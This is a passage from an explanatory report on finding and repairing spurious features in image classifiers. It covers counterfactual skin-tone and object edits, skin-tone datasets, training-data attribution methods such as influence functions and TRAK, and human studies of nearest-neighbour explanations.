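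One remedy is to have people check the edits. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes two sets of edited face photographs, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Five annotators saw each original next to its edited version. They judged whether the intended attribute had changed and whether the others had stayed the same, using a list of ten attributes that included hair length, pale skin and smiling. For sports photographs, the list could cover the shirt, the arms, the background and the skin. If only the ball is meant to change, pasting the original pixels back everywhere else is safer still.

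*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face in each photograph. The researchers edited each person's face to show ten combinations of race and gender while keeping the scene fixed. A face edited to another gender may not match the body, so they repeated their analysis using only edits that kept the person's original gender. The gaps they had found in models' answers about salary and education remained. In a photograph of an athlete, changing the skin colour of only the face would leave the arms and legs unchanged, so the edit has to include all visible skin.

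### A placebo edit

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed pixels directly instead of using a generative editor. The study tested programs that score how good an image looks. Developers use these programs to select training data for image generators. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real photographs of faces by up to 15 points on a standard 0-to-100 lightness scale and left the other pixels unchanged.

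One of the programs, LAION-Aesthetics, gave the unaltered photographs close to the highest scores, and the score fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker. As a placebo, Xu then applied the same change to everything except the skin, and the score fell by a similar amount. The ratio of the two drops was 0.81, with an uncertainty interval of 0.54 to 1.19. Most of the apparent effect of skin colour therefore came from the editing itself.

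The study also shows a risk of using artificial pictures. LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin on 54 computer-generated faces, but slightly favoured lighter skin on the real faces, where the effect was 6.5 times smaller. These programs don't assign classes, so the results are weak evidence about a sports classifier, but a test of the Obama error should use the same two checks. It should start from real photographs and include a placebo, such as darkening the shirt or the grass by as much as the skin.

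### Crossing the ball with skin tone

An experiment that changes the ball and the skin, separately and together, would answer most of the questions that the Obama photograph leaves open. It could work as follows:

1. Collect 200 photographs of people throwing an American football, half of them with lighter skin and half with darker skin.
2. Make four versions of each photograph: lighter skin without the ball, lighter skin with it, darker skin without the ball, and darker skin with it. Keep the pose, clothing and background fixed.
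3. Put all four through the same editing steps. In the versions with a ball, for example, remove the ball and then paste it back, so that traces of editing appear in every version.
4. Have people who have not seen the predictions reject failed edits. If one version fails, drop all four.
5. Run the network and record the scores for "basketball" and its main rivals.

Suppose that one photograph gave these scores for "basketball". The numbers are invented for illustration:

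| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Effect of darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the ball** | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| **With the ball** | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| **Effect of the ball** | +3 | +6 | |

The ball raises the score by 4.5 on average, the mean of 3 and 6. Darker skin raises it by 2.5, the mean of 1 and 4. The interaction is the difference between the two skin effects, 4 − 1 = 3, or equally between the two ball effects, 6 − 3 = 3. The ball and darker skin together therefore add three points more than the sum of what each adds alone.

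Suppose also that "racket" scores 7 in every version. Then only the version with both darker skin and the ball gets the label "basketball". Either removing the ball or lightening the skin changes that label, so this network would reproduce both published results. Without the interaction, the combined score would be 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the network would label all four versions "racket".

The interaction should be calculated from the scores, not the probabilities. In a network with no interaction, darker skin might raise the "basketball" score from 2 to 3 without a ball and from 5 to 6 with one. If the only competing class is "racket", with a score of 7, the probability of "basketball" rises from 0.7% to 1.8% without a ball and from 12% to 27% with one. The softmax creates this difference because the same change in score has a larger effect on the probability when the two classes' scores are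 closer.

The four versions of the Obama photograph would show what mattered in that picture. To learn what the network does in general, the researcher would calculate each effect for every photograph and average the results. If the interaction averaged 3 over 200 photographs with a standard deviation of 7, its standard error would be about 0.5, so the true average would probably lie between 2 and 4. Averages can hide effects that go in opposite directions, so the researcher would also plot the effects for individual photographs.

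More versions of the image could separate the effects of the ball's properties. A blue ball would test colour, a ball held at the waist would test position, and a water bottle in the air would test whether any object there has the same effect.

### The spurious score

A simpler measure counts how often adding a feature is enough to produce a class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call it the spurious score. For a feature c and a class j, it is

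SC = P(prediction for x with c added is j | prediction for x is not j)

where x is an image without the feature. If 500 such images are not predicted as "basketball", and adding a football in the air moves 60 of them to "basketball", the spurious score is 60/500, or 0.12.

To test explanation methods, Adebayo and colleagues needed networks that definitely did or did not rely on a feature. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of these features, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for all three features and every class. Many real networks probably fall between the two limits.

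The score depends heavily on the images used. In the invented table, darker skin never changes the label when there is no ball, so testing it on pictures without a ball would give a spurious score of 0. It does change the label when a ball is present, so the score on those pictures would be 1. A low score therefore doesn't rule out reliance on the feature in other pictures, and the test images should resemble the mistakes that raised the suspicion. The added feature must also be spurious. Adding a real basketball wouldn't test for a spurious feature, because "basketball" would then be a correct answer.

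### Measuring and changing skin tone

Researchers need to define "lighter" and "darker" skin before they can sort or edit photographs by skin tone. The oldest scale in common use, Fitzpatrick's, has six types. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that dermatologists developed it to describe how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and that it originally had four types. The two darkest came later, and critics still consider the scale skewed towards lighter skin. Ellis Monk, a Harvard researcher who studies social perception and inequality, designed a newer ten-tone scale to describe how skin looks.

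Schumann and colleagues tested the Monk scale with photographs of 19 people under different lighting. Five professional photographers in India mostly rated one person between tones 3 and 5, while five in the United States mostly chose 5 to 7. In a larger test, the researchers collected 25 ratings per image from trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. The median was within one step of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people. The researchers recommend at least ten ratings for each difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual total of three.

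In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) measured how closely annotators agree on skin tone in ordinary photographs. Three annotators each labelled the same 1,000 people. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. Because annotators often differ by one step, the two skin tones in the experiment should be several steps apart.

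A program can avoid disagreement between people by calculating skin tone from the pixels. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π, where L* is lightness and b* runs from blue to yellow. But this angle changes with the lighting. Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an angle of 45°. If a shadow lowers L* to 55 and b* stays the same, the angle drops to 18°. Xu treats a shift of 26° as about one Fitzpatrick type, so the shadow alone would move the person by roughly one type. Matias and colleagues warn that under intense light a person with the darkest Monk tone can look like tone 3. They also point out that the angle ignores the red-green part of the colour.

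Lighting also complicates edits to skin colour. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) argues that skin colour in a photograph mixes skin tone with lighting and camera settings, and that a single number can't describe it. Darkening the skin may affect a network the way a shadow would, and it also changes the contrast between the player and the background. Darkening the whole photograph would test for a general effect of light, and darkening only the shirt would test for an effect of contrast.

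Editing skin colour also leaves the rest of a person's appearance unchanged. Xu notes that changing lightness doesn't reproduce a change in perceived race, which also depends on hair texture and face shape. Even if the edit had no effect on the "basketball" score, the network might still respond to hair texture or face shape. An earlier experiment may have the same limitation. According to *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019), researchers varied only the skin type of faces and found very little effect on programs that classify gender.

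### Photographs with skin-tone labels

Researchers who need photographs for these tests can choose from several collections:

| Collection | Contents | Skin-tone labels |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations, version 1 | 45,186 videos of 3,011 people | Fitzpatrick, from annotators |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 26,467 videos of 5,567 people | Fitzpatrick and Monk, from annotators |
| FACET | about 32,000 images showing 50,000 people | Monk, from annotators |
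| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people | six Fitzpatrick tones, from the people themselves |
| Skin Tone in the Wild | 42,313 images of 3,564 people | Monk, one label per person from annotators |

FHIBE, which Sony AI released in 2025, is the best suited of these to the experiment above. Most of its photographs show the whole body, whereas Casual Conversations version 2 shows mainly heads and shoulders, largely indoors. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the people photographed reported both their natural skin tone and how it looks in each photograph. They also labelled their pose and what they were doing with any object, which would help with matching. The makers intended the dataset to be used for image editing, among other things.

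FHIBE has fewer people with lighter skin. Its terms allow developers to test networks on it, but to train them only for methods that detect or reduce bias. According to Matias and colleagues, the licences of FACET and Casual Conversations version 2 forbid training. *Skin Tone in the Wild* offers an open alternative, but it consists of faces, so it wouldn't help much with balls and arm positions.

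Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test programs for seven tasks, such as finding people and outlining their bodies. People with darker skin were more often in the groups with the worst results, but the pattern varied. One face detector did worst on men of African ancestry with the second-lightest skin type, while another did best on women of the same ancestry and skin type. Differences were much larger between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them, so skin tone is a poor substitute for ancestry. These results make an effect of skin tone on a sports label more plausible, but they don't measure it, because they compare real photographs and come from programs that find or outline people instead of naming a sport.

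### Letting the network propose the edits

All the tests so far start with a suspicion. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a system that finds the features itself and then trains the network not to rely on them. It is called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD, and repeats four steps:

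1. Take an image and choose a class other than its own.
2. Have a generative model make a small change that leads the network to predict the chosen class.
3. Show both versions to a teacher, who decides whether the change affected what really defines the class.
4. If it didn't, add the altered image to the training data with its original label, and retrain the network.

Suppose a network has to separate smiling from serious faces, and smiling faces in the training data usually have a copyright tag in the corner. The generative model may change the network's prediction from "serious" to "smiling" by adding a tag. The teacher sees that the face is still serious, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the label "serious". This gives the network an example of a serious face with a tag. The teacher doesn't need to suspect the tag beforehand. Because CFKD adds corrected images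 instead of removing suspect ones, it can work even if the original data have no exceptions to the spurious pattern.

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks. They measured accuracy separately for each of the two classes, with and without the spurious feature, then averaged the four results. A network that used only the spurious feature would score 50%, because it would be right in two groups and wrong in the other two.

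| Task | Spurious feature | Before | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | **94.5%** |
| Smiling or serious (CelebA) | copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | **79.6%** |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | being male or female | 72.7% | 77.5% | **79.1%** |
| Cancer in tissue slides | hospital that made the slide | 55.3% | **81.3%** | 78.7% |
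| Stage of follicles in rat ovaries | size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | **83.9%** |

The follicle task shows why ordinary accuracy can mislead. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small follicles at the early stage and 459 show large ones at the later stage. A network that classified images only by size would be right for 1,235 of them, or 82%, but its average accuracy across the four combinations of size and stage would be 50%.

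CFKD came first on four of the five tasks. Its lead was large on the two with artificial correlations but only 1.6 points on hair colour. The comparison was somewhat unfair to CFKD, because the other correction methods received labels showing which images had the spurious feature.

A more serious limitation is that the teacher in most of the experiments was another network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Someone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one. People acted as teachers only for the squares, where their answers improved the network. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the gains came from the judgements and not just from having more images.

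The results also depend on the generative model. On the tissue slides, CFKD raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with the researchers' preferred generator, but three others left it unchanged or lowered it. A weak generator may never produce the change that exposes a spurious feature, which would leave the teacher with nothing to correct.

All five tasks have two classes, so an image can be changed towards only one other class. ImageNet has 999 classes besides "basketball", and changing the Obama photograph towards "racket" might reveal different features from changing it towards "rugby ball".

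## Whether the neighbours are the training images that shaped the prediction

Suppose that replacing the snow around the misclassified van with dry asphalt changes the prediction from "snowplough" to "van". The network then relies on snow, and anyone who wants to repair it needs to know which training images caused this. The ten nearest neighbours may not be those images, even though they are the obvious candidates. Training images affect a prediction only through the network's weights, and an image can be very close to the van without having had much effect on the weights.

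*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* includes an example small enough to solve exactly. A model has to learn the rule y = x₁ + x₂ from a set of points. It uses ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and penalises large weights. All but one of the training points have x₂ = 0, so only the remaining point carries any information about x₂. Let that point be (0, 5), with the label 5, and let the penalty be 1. For the test point (0, 1), the model predicts 0.96, close to the correct answer of 1. If the other training points include (0.5, 0), this is a much nearer neighbour, at a distance of 1.1 instead of 4. Yet leaving it out would not change the prediction at all, while leaving out (0, 5) would reduce the prediction to 0. (Cosine similarity would choose the right point here, because (0, 5) and (0, 1) have the same direction, but it also ignores what the other training points contribute.)

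### Influence functions

Training-data attribution estimates how a prediction would change without particular training images. The direct method is to remove an image, retrain the network and compare the predictions. Checking every ImageNet training image this way would take about 1.3 million training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It approximates the effect of removing one training image as

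Δ ≈ (1/n) · g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

- Δ is the estimated rise in the loss on the test image. If it is positive, the training image was helping the network to get the test image right.
- n is the number of training images.
- g_train is the gradient of the loss on the training image with respect to the weights. It describes how strongly this image still pulls on each weight.
- g_test is the same gradient for the test image, and describes how its loss would respond to a change in each weight.
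- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the effect in directions where the other training images hold the weights firmly in place.

To study a mistake, a researcher can compute the test loss for the label the network predicted. A large positive Δ then means that the training image supported the prediction "snowplough".

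A network with only two weights is enough to show why H matters. Suppose the test image has the gradient (2, 1), and H is 10 for the first weight, 1 for the second and 0 elsewhere:

| Training image | Gradient | Cosine similarity to the test gradient | n × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | **0.99** | 2 × 3/10 + 1 × 1/1 = 1.6 |
| B | (1, 2) | 0.80 | 2 × 1/10 + 1 × 2/1 = **2.2** |

Image A pulls the weights in almost the same direction as the test image does, but removing image B would change the prediction more. A mainly affects the first weight, and hundreds of other images may also keep that weight near its current value.

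The influence of a training image also depends on how well the model fits it. Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, influence is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the training example's correct label. A snowplough image recognised with a probability of 0.99 therefore has a fortieth of the influence of an otherwise identical one recognised with a probability of 0.6. The most typical snowploughs may be close neighbours of the van but have little individual influence.

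Koh and Liang found cases in which a training image's influence on a prediction did not match its resemblance to the test image. When they trained a model to separate handwritten ones from sevens, some training images of sevens made it less likely to recognise a particular test seven. In another experiment, they retrained only the last layer of Inception V3 to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. Some of the most helpful images for recognising a test fish were photographs of dogs that the network treated as very different from the test fish. A search limited to the predicted class could not have returned them. But they compared influence with distance between pixels, so the experiment doesn't show how closely distance in the last hidden layer would have matched influence.

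The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of most deep networks. Koh and Liang tested it on a partly trained image network with only 2,616 weights. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes they measured after removing each image and training further.

The results can be hard to interpret on larger networks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports that influence functions often returned atypical images that the network fitted badly, and cites earlier work in which the same few images came up for many test images. This resembles the problem of hubs in a neighbour search, but the cause here is high training loss.

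### Datamodels and TRAK

In 2022, Ilyas and co-workers introduced datamodels, which answer the leave-out question more directly but take much more computation. They trained a great many networks, each on a random subset of the training set, and recorded how strongly each network's output favoured the correct class for a test image. They then used regression to give every training image a score, so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts the output of a network trained on that subset. A training image gets a high score if networks trained on it tend to do better on the test image than networks trained without it.

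*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimates similar scores from far fewer networks. It treats a trained network as if its output were a linear function of its weights. This turns the problem into logistic regression with each image's gradient as the input, for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. TRAK compresses the gradients from millions of numbers to a few thousand by random projection, averages the results over several networks, and sets small scores to zero.

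To compare methods, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. They checked whether each method's scores ranked the halves in the same order as the networks' actual outputs. They concluded that representation similarity could not make meaningful predictions of this kind. Influence functions also did much worse than TRAK.

A random half of the training set contains about half of any test image's neighbours, so this comparison depends heavily on small effects from thousands of other images. Removing the ten snowploughs, or a few hundred images like them, would be a better test of whether those ten mattered.

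### Removing similar images and retraining

In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) ranked the training images by similarity to each test image, removed the most similar ones and retrained the network from scratch. They searched for the smallest number of removals that made the network misclassify the test image. On CIFAR-10, they used 100 test images and averaged over five networks for each removal.

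| Ranking method | Networks trained to make the ranking | Misclassified after fewer than 500 removals | Misclassified after at most 1,280 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 23% | **55%** |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 500 is a tenth of a class. Changing labels had a much larger effect than removing images. When Singla and colleagues relabelled fewer than 30 similar training images as the class the network ranked second, the network misclassified 47% of the test images. The rate was 20% for TRAK with 100 networks and 50% for datamodels with 300,000 networks.

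Another test used 30 ImageNet photographs that an 18-layer ResNet usually classified correctly. For four of them, removing fewer than 16 similar images from the training set was enough to cause a mistake. For 16 of them, it took fewer than 130, or about a tenth of a class's training images. Choosing the images to remove using TRAK with four networks worked much less well.

The ImageNet figures probably make the predictions look more fragile than they are. Each removal was tested on only one network, and the search keeps the smallest number of removals that led to a mistake, so a network that misclassifies the image by chance lowers the estimate. On CIFAR-10, the paper doesn't say whether the network already misclassified any of the 100 test images before the removals. Its accuracy was just over 92%, so it could have misclassified several. The researchers also didn't remove random images of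 the same class for comparison. The large differences between rankings still show that it matters which images are removed.

Nearest-neighbour explanations depend on how similarity is measured. Singla and colleagues used representations from a separate network, not from the classifier they were explaining. They trained this network with MoCo, a self-supervised method. Such methods train without class labels, for example by making two altered copies of a photograph have similar representations. Representations from networks trained on labels, which an ordinary neighbour search uses, did worse than those from all but one of the self-supervised methods.

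The researchers also searched only the test image's true class, which worked better than searching every class. Within the class, they replaced Euclidean distance with a linear classifier trained to separate the test image from all the training images. The training images closest to the test image's side of the boundary rank highest. This ranking gives more weight to whatever is unusual about the test image, and the researchers found smaller sets of images to remove by using it.

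Gradient similarity, which Hanawa and colleagues recommend, beat representations from a network trained on labels. It even beat the MoCo ranking when fewer than 200 images could be removed. A similarity measure tuned to match human judgements did no better than MoCo, so images that looked more alike to people were not more influential.

Similarity did poorly on the test with random subsets. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.22 for TRAK with 100 networks and 0.56 for datamodels with 300,000 networks. Singla and colleagues had to adapt their method for this test, since it was designed to find only images that support a prediction. The results together suggest that similarity is a good first guess at which training images most strongly support a prediction, but a poor guide to the other images that shaped it. The datamodels with 300,000 networks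 also found smaller sets of images to remove on CIFAR-10 than similarity did.

All these experiments removed images of the true class to make a correct prediction fail. To explain why the Obama photograph was classified as "basketball", a researcher would have to remove its "basketball" neighbours from the training set and see whether retrained networks stopped predicting that class.

### Evidence from image generators

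Researchers face the same problem when tracing an image generator's output to training images. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) used generators whose influential training images the researchers had chosen themselves. It reports that off-the-shelf representations such as CLIP picked out these images far more often than chance, but cautions that visual similarity isn't equivalent to influence.

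Dai and Gifford (2024) found in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* that a generated image's nearest neighbours and the training images that shaped it diverge as training sets grow. They built generators that averaged the outputs of 22 or 24 networks, each trained on about half the data. Each training image, or in some datasets each artist or celebrity, was assigned to a different combination of networks, so switching off those networks removed its influence without retraining.

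With a few hundred training images, removing the one most similar to a generated picture tended to change that picture more than removing most of the others did. With larger training sets, removing the most similar image had about the same effect as removing one at random. For a generator trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford found training images very close to the generated digits, but removing them did not visibly change those digits.

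The agreement was modest even for small training sets. With 384 training images, the eight most similar and the eight most influential shared at least one image for 272 of 1,024 generated pictures, compared with about 159 expected by chance. When the researchers retrained a generator without each image in turn, the figure was 283. The results for the largest training sets are less certain because the researchers fully analysed only six pictures from each generator trained on 50,000 CIFAR images.

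Similar images may still matter as a group even as the gap grows. If a training set has hundreds of nearly identical sevens, the generator would work without any one of them but might fail if all were removed. Dai and Gifford found that the largest change from removing any single source shrank as training sets grew, so in large sets the ranking of individual images depends on tiny differences. They note that they did not study removing several sources together.

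Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, did remove images in groups. They generated 110 pictures with a model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs. For each picture, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked training images, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much its loss on the picture rose. The table gives the rise in thousandths:

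| Ranking method | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 | – |
| Pixels | 3.59 | 3.64 | 3.98 | 0.6 seconds |
| DINO | 4.76 | 5.60 | 8.06 | 0.01 seconds |
| DINO and caption, tuned | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 | 0.02 seconds |
| Unlearning | **5.83** | **7.13** | **10.70** | 2.3 hours |

The unlearning method adjusts the generator to forget the generated picture, then checks which training images the generator now handles worse. Wang and colleagues used the method's rankings to tune a combination of caption representations and image representations from DINO, a self-supervised network, so that a fast similarity search would return more of the influential images.

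Retraining without random images raised the loss by about 3.5 thousandths, whatever the number removed. Beyond that increase, DINO achieved 54% of the unlearning method's effect with 500 images removed and 63% with 4,000. Tuning raised these shares to 76% and 81%. Untuned similarity therefore found much of the influence in a group of images, even though Dai and Gifford would expect single images to matter very little in a training set of that size. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026).

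Individual training images probably lose their influence in classifiers too, because ImageNet is several times larger than any training set in Dai and Gifford's study, and a classifier's label often stays the same when its scores change slightly. Blaming the Obama error on one neighbouring photograph would therefore be unwise. The claim that a group of photographs caused it, such as basketball photographs with a ball in the air, is more plausible and easier to test.

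The numbers for generators don't apply to classifiers. A generator has to reproduce a whole picture, including its background and colours, while a classifier can ignore anything that doesn't help separate the classes. A classifier's training images can also count against a prediction, depending on their labels. A photograph of a van in snow, labelled "van", would look much like the misclassified van but would have pushed the network away from the mistake.

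### The sheep and the red square

Sometimes the cause of a mistake is visible only in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* demonstrates this with an 18-layer ResNet trained to tell sheep from cows. The researchers added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and left the test images unchanged. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of a sheep, so it often labelled sheep in the test images as cows.

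They first tried Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, on one of the misclassified sheep images, and it mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not show the cause of the mistake, which was the missing square, because a heatmap can only highlight what is in the image.

The researchers then used gradient similarity to find the most influential training images, which were sheep with the red square. To see which part of a training image mattered, they calculated

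saliency = ∇ₓ cos(g_test, g_train)

where x is the training image and g_test and g_train are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, as before. The result shows how a small change in each pixel of the training image would affect its similarity to the test image. Averaging over copies with random noise makes the map less speckled. In the sheep image, the map was concentrated on the red square.

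The demonstration is clear, but the paper shows only one misclassified sheep and gives no error rate. A broader check used 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. The researchers kept only the most influential pixels of each training image, filled in the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one step on the resulting image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The maps therefore contain some information about influence. However, one training step is very different from retraining, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept 70% of the pixels.

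An ordinary neighbour search might also have exposed the square, depending on the images searched. The nearest cows would have looked normal, because none of them had a square. The nearest sheep would probably all have had one, and a viewer could have noticed that the test image didn't. This is another reason to search the true class, and to look for something the neighbours share and the test image lacks. A subtler feature, such as a slight difference in colour between two cameras, would be much easier to miss without a map.

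The same method can explain mistakes that don't involve planted features. When a network labelled a sheep "dog", the two most harmful training images were a dalmatian and a photograph of a dog and a sheep. The map of the second image highlighted the dog. The photograph could have appeared in a row of neighbours because of its sheep, and a viewer couldn't have told which animal mattered.

### Changing the training images

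Papernot and McDaniel suggested repairing a network by removing or adding training images, but didn't test this. Repair is simplest when the training set has wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the emails and correcting the labels. Checking the most influential emails first restored accuracy with fewer checks than checking those with the highest loss first or checking in random order.

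They also created a problem by removing training data from a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the training data, three had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. This suggests that the right repair is to add data from more children rather than delete the four.

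Spurious features are harder to repair, because the model learns them from many images, which usually have correct labels. Deleting enough of these images to have an effect can damage correct predictions, as Singla and colleagues' results show. Suppose that the "snowplough" and "van" classes have 1,300 training images each, and that 90% of the snowploughs and 10% of the vans are in snow. Removing 1,040 snowploughs on snow and 1,040 vans on dry roads would make snow equally common in both classes, but would leave only 260 images in each. Adding 1,040 snowploughs on dry roads and 1,040 vans in snow would achieve the same balance without losing any data.

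It matters which of these images the developers add. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports a second patch experiment, in which networks were trained with 17 different shares of patched dogs, from none to all. As the share rose, the networks soon began to misclassify ships with the patch, but they still recognised dogs without it until nearly all the training dogs had one. Some unpatched dogs in the training set were thus enough for the networks to recognise dogs without the patch, but not enough to stop them misclassifying ships with it.

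By the same reasoning, adding snowploughs on dry roads may help the model classify a snowplough in July but do little for a van in a blizzard. For the van, the training set needs other vehicles in snow. Similarly, if edits showed that skin colour contributed to the Obama error, adding Black athletes to other sports classes would probably help more than adding white basketball players, since the "basketball" class is already nearly balanced.

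A successful repair can lower ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test set has 500 snowploughs and 500 vans, with the same mix of snow as above. A network that looks only at snow gets 90% of them right, but its average accuracy over the four combinations of vehicle and snow is 50%. A repaired network that is right 85% of the time in every combination loses five points of ordinary accuracy and gains 35 points on the average of the four. A company whose customers only photograph snowploughs in winter would be worse off with the lower ordinary accuracy.

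Experiments with other repairs support the emphasis on balance. CFKD, which adds edited images with corrected labels, raised the average over such combinations on all five tasks tested. Hill and colleagues studied a repair that takes less computation because it retrains only the last layer, using held-out images. They attribute its success mainly to a better balance of groups in those images.

### Checking a repair

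Retraining changes some predictions even if the training images stay the same, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Park and colleagues point out that no attribution method can trace such differences to the data. A single retrained network that now labels the van correctly is therefore weak evidence. A better check could work as follows:

1. Before changing the training set, put aside test images with the same kind of mistake, and don't use them to choose what to remove or add.
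2. Train ten networks on the repaired set. Train ten more on a control set, made by removing or adding the same number of random images from the same classes.
3. Compare accuracy for each combination of class and feature, as well as ordinary accuracy for all classes.
4. Repeat the counterfactual edit. Replacing snow with asphalt should now change the scores much less than before.

Eight of the ten control networks might call the van a snowplough, while only two of the repaired ones do. If the repair had no effect, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The control networks also show how much of any loss in accuracy comes from changing the size of the training set.

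The other features from the original row of neighbours are also worth retesting. A network that can no longer use snow to recognise snowploughs may start to use orange paint, and would then mislabel a van with an orange stripe, with or without snow.

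## Whether people find spurious features this way

A nearest-neighbour explanation helps people find a spurious feature only if they notice that feature in the images. Since 2021, researchers have tested several kinds of explanation on people, but in most of these experiments the participants only had to judge whether a label was correct. In the few where they had to judge what a network relied on, they often missed it.

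### Judging whether a label is correct

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran what they believe was the first test of nearest-neighbour explanations with people, reported in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. They recruited 320 lay participants, about half for a test with all ImageNet classes and half for one with dog breeds only. Each participant saw 30 test photographs, each with the label that a 34-layer ResNet had given it and the network's confidence, and had to say whether each label was right.

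One group saw nothing else. Another also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, by straight-line distance in the last block of layers. Three more groups saw heatmaps. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation both mark the regions that matter to the prediction, while salient-object detection marks the most prominent object without using the classifier at all. The table shows the average accuracy of each group:

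| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | **61.71%** |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object detection | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three neighbours | **76.08%** | 57.20% |

A third of the photographs were correctly labelled, a third were mislabelled, and a third were altered to fool the network. Two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. All the groups scored lower than that on dog breeds.

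On ImageNet, neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM and salient-object detection. Nguyen and colleagues found that neighbours often exposed a wrong label by looking different from the test photograph. When the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", the neighbours showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Neighbours also helped to confirm some correct labels, such as "African hunting dog" for a picture in which the animals were partly hidden. But all participants, including those without an explanation, had already seen a definition of the class and three typical training images before each question. The gain could have come from seeing images close to the test photograph or simply from seeing three more images. Testing a group with three extra random images would have shown which.

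When the classifier mislabelled a dog's breed, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one, and participants accepted the wrong label. Yet participants shown neighbours scored highest on dogs when the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match the usual mix of easy and hard cases. They scored 82.88%, against 81.14% for a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. About 71% of the photographs in that mix have a correct label with high confidence, so a tendency to accept labels raises the score. How useful neighbours seem therefore depends on how many labels in a test are wrong.

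The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five who used Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%, and the six who used three neighbours averaged 76.67%. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. No experts took the test without explanations, so neighbours may have raised scores or heatmaps may have lowered them.

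### Neighbours can make a wrong label convincing

The same group's later work gives more reason for caution. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested 709 people on ImageNet photographs and on bird species. One of their classifiers predicted the most common class among the 20 nearest training images. Participants saw up to five of the neighbours from that class, so the images they saw had actually been used to make the prediction.

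Even so, participants with these neighbours scored 75.76% on ImageNet, while those who saw only a ResNet's label and confidence scored 81.56%. The scores on birds were 64.75% with neighbours and 65.50% without. The groups saw different photographs and predictions, so the neighbours may not explain the whole difference.

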